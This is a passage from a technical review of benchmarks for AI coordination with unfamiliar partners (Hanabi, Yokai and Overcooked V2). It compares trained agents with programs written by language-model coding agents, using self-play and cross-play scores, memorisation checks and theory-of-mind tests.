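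This gap reflects more than inference, because in the hidden version the persuader also has to plan its questions, remember the answers and judge when it knows enough. Moore and colleagues accept that limits in planning or memory could explain o3's result. A third version could give the persuader a transcript of the target's answers but no summary of its views, which would remove the need to plan questions.

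The size of the gap can also mislead. People did slightly worse against the program when they could see its mind, but this lack of a gap doesn't prove that they inferred its mind well without seeing it, because they may have made little use of the extra information.

Results also depend on whom the player is trying to persuade. In the hidden version, o3 succeeded 6% of the time with the program and 51% of the time with people who had been assigned values, even though it asked the people almost no questions. When the researchers replayed those conversations, they found that the same facts would have persuaded the program in only 2% of the games. People may have volunteered what they wanted to know, or agreed to a proposal that left them no worse off. With such a cooperative partner, a player can succeed without working out what the partner thinks.

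### What can pass without a partner model

| Method | What could still pass | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the partner's thoughts | A player that describes its own thoughts, or one that has learned the usual answers | Give the two players different knowledge, values or conventions |
| Prediction of the partner's next move | A program that predicts what most players would do | Include partners who act differently in the same position |
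| Swapping the partner | A cautious player whose fixed strategy suits every partner | Choose partners who require different replies to the same move |
| Concealing or revealing information | A player that succeeds without using the partner's views, and so does equally well in both versions | Choose a partner whose views determine which moves succeed |

An agent could also pass many prediction tests by counting one partner's past moves. To distinguish this counting from theory of mind, researchers need situations where the partner's belief leads to a move that its past habits would not predict.

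The swapping test depends on how different the partners are. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring this by taking the best reply to one partner, using it against another, and calculating how many points it loses compared with the best reply to that second partner. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing paper is the best reply to an opponent who always chooses rock. It loses one point per round against an opponent who always chooses paper and two against one who always chooses scissors. The average loss across the three opponents is one point per round, so a fixed reply does badly in this test. In Hanabi, by contrast, the literal-content program loses almost nothing when its partner comes from another training run.

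Swapping opponents can also expose a player that has learned to beat only one kind. In the hide-and-seek study, Xie and colleagues trained a model that, as seeker, gained 38 points per match against an opponent that repeated winning choices but lost about 9 per match against GPT-5.4.

The Hanabi test with invented conventions, suggested earlier for coding agents, could combine these checks if the agent also had to predict each partner's next move. A fixed strategy would be an unlikely explanation if the agent's predictions changed to suit each partner and it scored nearly as well without the written description as with it. The agent might still have learned only a partner's habits, such as playing its newest card after a colour hint, rather than what the partner believes.

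## Yokai and Overcooked V2 as alternative tests

Several training methods now average more than 24 of 25 points in Hanabi with partners from other training runs, so inter-seed cross-play no longer separates the best methods and leaves little room to show improvement. Methods tuned on Hanabi may also suit only that game. Yokai, another card game, and Overcooked V2, a cooking game played on a grid, are newer benchmarks that address these problems.

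### Sorting cards that move

Yokai is a cooperative game by Julien Griffon in which players sort face-down cards by colour. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues turned it into a benchmark in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2026). The published game has 16 cards in four colours, but most of their experiments use nine cards in three colours. The cards start in a square, and the team wins if the cards of each colour end up in one connected group.

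On each turn in Yokai, a player secretly looks at two cards and then moves one card, keeping the layout connected. The player then either turns over a hint card or places a face-up hint card on a card in the layout. Each hint card shows one or more colours, and once it is placed, nobody can look at or move the card beneath it.

In the nine-card game, two players share four hint cards. Each hint card takes one turn to reveal and another to place, so a game lasts at most eight turns. A player may also end the game at the start of a turn. If the cards are sorted, the team scores 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one revealed but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint, and loses 1 for each wrong hint. If they are not sorted, the team loses.

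A team that uses all four hints correctly and wins scores only 4 points. Stopping after six turns is worth up to 8 points, and stopping after four is worth up to 12. But a player who stops after six turns has seen at most six of the nine cards, and at most four after four turns. The player has to learn about the others from hints, elimination and the partner's moves.

Players see which cards their partner looks at, but not those cards' colours. Suppose Bob remembers that card 1 is blue. Alice looks at cards 1 and 2 and moves card 1 next to card 2. Bob can infer that card 2, which he has never seen, is also blue. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also describe a second-order case, in which Alice learns the colour of a card she has not seen because Bob adds it to a group she started. Her inference depends on Bob having understood her earlier move.

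### How Yokai differs from Hanabi

In Hanabi, each belief is about a numbered position in a player's hand. Yokai players must track which card is which as the cards move around the table, and no player sees the whole board.

Hints are also less reliable in Yokai than in Hanabi, where the rules require them to be true. A Yokai player may put a red-and-green hint on a blue card, and even a correct two-colour hint doesn't identify the card's colour. This weakens off-belief learning, whose first level relies on the literal content of hints.

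Yokai players can decide to stop the game early, and Hanabi has no equivalent decision. That decision shows whether a player knows enough about the board, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues report how often teams stop early and how often they are right.

In the "perfect memory" setting, the software keeps showing each player the colours of the cards that player has looked at, even after the cards move. This resembles the record of past hints in Hanabi's software. With "imperfect memory", as at a real table, players must remember the colours themselves.

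### Results in Yokai

The table shows average scores in two-player games. The results for trained networks come from Ruhdorfer and colleagues, and those for programs written by language models come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. A dash marks a setting with no reported result.

| Method or author of the program | 9 cards, perfect memory: with itself | 9 cards, perfect memory: other runs | 9 cards, imperfect memory: other runs | 16 cards, perfect memory: other runs |
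|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | – | 0.0 |
| IPPO with a large entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 | – | – |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | – |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

The large entropy bonus, which nearly closed the gap in Hanabi, leaves a gap of 3.4 points in Yokai. Programs trained with it stopped early and won 95% of their games with copies of themselves, but only 50% with partners from other runs. With three players, when the bonus was raised far enough to make runs agree, the programs learned to end the game on the first turn. They won about 4% of their games, roughly the share of deals in which the cards are already sorted (1 in 28).

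Ruhdorfer and colleagues point out that the ranking of methods reverses between the two games, with Other-Play first in Yokai and high-entropy training first in Hanabi. In Yokai, Other-Play is clearly ahead of off-belief learning. Its lead over high-entropy training is less certain, since it is only 0.7 and the high-entropy average has a standard error of 0.8.

Other-Play's result also depends on which symmetries the researchers thought of. When they shuffled only the colours, as in Hanabi, programs from different training runs averaged 2.1 points together. Programs trained together could still agree on, say, collecting the first group in the top left corner. Rotating each player's view of the board removed such agreements and raised the average to 4.8.

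The researchers also tried to read the networks' beliefs by fitting simple models to predict each card's colour from a network's internal state. The predictions were worse when the network played with a partner from another training run. This suggests that the network had poorer beliefs about the board, but the models were fitted on games between copies of the same network, so unfamiliar positions could also explain part of the drop.

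Programs written by coding agents did much better. Those written by Astra lost only 0.2 points when they were paired with programs from other runs. Even when Astra had to write each program in a single reply, without running it, the programs averaged 5.7 when paired across runs in the nine-card game with perfect memory, more than any trained method.

The programs' lead in the imperfect-memory column comes partly from better memory. A programmer can store each colour in a variable, while a neural network has to learn to remember. Other-Play averaged only 0.3 even with a larger memory network.

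Fable's 6.9 in this setting is above the human reference of 5.7, but that reference comes from only five people, aged 24 to 28. They played 25 games in pairs, with one practice game and then five scored games per pair. They had little experience with Yokai and could get used to each other between games. They stopped early in 65% of games and won all of those. The standard error is 0.5, so Fable's lead of 1.2 points is probably real for these players, while Astra's lead of 0.8 could be chance.

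If its partner has looked at two cards and puts them side by side, one of Astra's programs for the 16-card game treats this as tentative evidence that their colours match, and uses it to choose its next move. But the program ignores this evidence when deciding whether to end the game, which is the decision that earns the most points. It ends the game only when it is certain of every colour from other evidence. This may be why the 16-card average of 8.0 is just one point more than a team earns by placing all seven hints correctly and winning.

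### What the first Overcooked tested

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They fetch ingredients, fill a pot, put the soup on a plate and deliver it, and each delivery earns the team points. Researchers have used a version of this game since 2019 to test cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither needs to tell the other what is in it.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked why separately trained programs still failed when they cooked together. They suspected that the programs had never encountered the positions a new partner produced, such as plates on an unusual counter, rather than that their conventions conflicted. To test this, they collected positions from games between different programs and started each program's training games from them, while still training every program only with copies of itself.

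| Kitchen | Gap between self-play and cross-play, ordinary training | Gap after training from varied positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |

In two kitchens, cross-play scores were almost as high as self-play scores even before the new training, and in a third kitchen the new training nearly closed the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly tests whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar positions. The evidence is weaker for the last two kitchens, where cross-play scores remained about a quarter below self-play scores.

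They also built a guessing game in which low cross-play scores have nothing to do with conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and must press one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, depending on the pet. Odd numbers always mean one pet and even numbers the other, so Bob can guess correctly with any Alice. But programs trained with copies of themselves failed with other partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used.

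### Hidden recipes

Overcooked V2 gives the cooks something to communicate. Each cook sees only the area nearby, the recipe changes at random, and a sign showing the recipe is visible only from close to it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one can cost 20. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen, with two kitchens of each kind:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the sign and the other cooks. The first can press a button that shows the recipe to both, at a cost of 5 points. This is a longer version of the pet game, in which Alice could pay to remove the barrier.
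- In Demo Cook, there is no button. The cook who sees the sign has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button either, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. They have to agree on a signal while they play.

The last kind tests whether an agent can learn a partner's conventions during play, which Hanabi's usual tests leave out. Suppose Alice puts a marker on the left counter for one recipe and on the right counter for the other. Another partner may do the opposite, so Bob can't rely on one fixed reading of the marker. He has to try a dish, see whether it was right and adjust.

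The next table gives average scores. The fourth column shows the highest score in each kitchen among six trained methods, which include ordinary self-play, Other-Play and methods that train with a varied group of partners.

| Kitchen | Self-play training: with itself | Self-play training: other runs | Best trained method: other runs | GPT-6 Astra's programs: other runs | Claude Fable 5.1's programs: other runs |
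|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Ordinary self-play programs deliver so many wrong dishes with unfamiliar partners that their average scores fall below zero in four kitchens. Training from varied positions helped a lot in Demo Cook Simple, where it produced the 112, but every gap stayed large, so unfamiliar positions are no longer the main obstacle. In the test-time kitchens, even the best trained methods earn about one correct delivery per game or less.

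A smaller gap between self-play and cross-play scores can again be misleading. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a method that finds a game's symmetries automatically instead of taking them from the researcher. In Grounded Simple, it raised the cross-play average from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play average fell from 162 to 28, which accounts for most of the narrowing.

### Adapting to a partner's signals

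The coding agents' programs beat every trained method between runs in all six kitchens. Some contain an explicit model of the partner. In one of Astra's programs for Test-Time Simple, the cook who knows the recipe places a marker, watches which ingredient the other cook adds, remembers each marker's effect, and reuses the markers that worked. If a marker changes after cooking has begun, the other cook treats the change as a correction and revises its interpretation of the marker. One of Fable's programs for Test-Time Wide weighs 17 explanations of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing.

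High scores do not prove that the programs needed this, because Astra's marker code starts with the signal that lines up with the ingredient, and another Astra program may well start with the same idea. But there is some evidence that shared starting ideas were not enough. In Test-Time Wide, Astra's first drafts averaged 176 when paired with themselves and only 36 when paired with drafts from other runs. Revision raised these averages to 214 and 177.

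The adaptation also has limits. While working on Test-Time Simple, Fable wrote some alternative partners to test its program against. According to its log, a partner that signalled by the number of markers remained incompatible after the revisions. Researchers could make this a standard test by scrambling the signalling codes of each program's partners.

### Did the models know the kitchens?

The Overcooked V2 kitchens have been public since 2025, so *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* includes a quiz that asks models to name the six kitchens, describe the difficulty in each and draw the floor plans.

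Astra named none of the six kitchens, scored zero on their difficulties and strategies, and could not draw them. Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, though no model drew one exactly. Yet Astra's programs scored about 170 between runs, averaged over the six kitchens, and Fable's scored about 175. If knowing the kitchens had been the main reason for the high scores, Fable should have been much further ahead.

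The quiz is good evidence that Astra had not memorised solutions, but weaker evidence about its broader knowledge. Astra may know the original Overcooked and many similar games, and all its runs share that knowledge. The quiz did not cover Yokai, whose rules are on the web.

The researchers designed two further kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which no model could have seen.

| Program | Block Grid: with itself | Block Grid: other runs | Pipeline Cook: with itself | Pipeline Cook: other runs |
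|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 45 | 64 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

In Block Grid, the trained network was the best player when paired with a copy of itself, but it lost two thirds of its score when paired with networks from other training runs, while the programs lost little. In Pipeline Cook, one of Astra's programs leaves out of its shopping list any ingredients it has recently seen its partner carrying. This predicts what the partner will do next without modelling what the partner believes. Agents can't rely on a memorised floor plan in the new kitchens, but ordinary self-play was the only trained method in the comparison.

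### What each game can still measure

When Ruhdorfer and colleagues presented Yokai in August 2026, they described the 16-card version and the three- and four-player versions as unsolved even in self-play. Trained methods had made no more progress in the test-time kitchens of Overcooked V2. By the end of November, coding agents had scored 8.0 in 16-card Yokai and 218 in the harder test-time kitchen.

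Both games still distinguish between methods that train agents from scratch. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* used Demo Cook Simple for that purpose in October 2026. The games also distinguish weaker language models from stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 0.7 between runs in nine-card Yokai with perfect memory and 4 in Test-Time Wide.

The gap between self-play and cross-play has nearly closed for the strongest coding agents in nine-card Yokai, as it has for trained networks in Hanabi, but the score itself is still informative. An average of 7.5 is about what a team earns by stopping after six turns and nearly always winning. To score much higher, a player has to stop after looking at no more than four of the nine cards and rely heavily on inference from its partner's hints and moves, which the game was meant to test. The coding agents played only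 the two-player version, so the three- and four-player versions also remain open as tests.

Overcooked V2 has more room for new tests, because a researcher can describe a kitchen in a few lines of text. Some strong models also still have a gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the Test-Time Wide kitchen. Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 209 there when paired with themselves and 120 when paired with programs from other runs.

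Programs by different language models played well together in both Yokai and Overcooked V2, but, as in Hanabi, the models may have learned from much the same text. In Hanabi, programs that had looked almost perfectly compatible between runs did worse with the human proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot. The coding agents' programs were not tested with such partners in the other two games, and the 25 human games of Yokai are too few to build a human proxy from.
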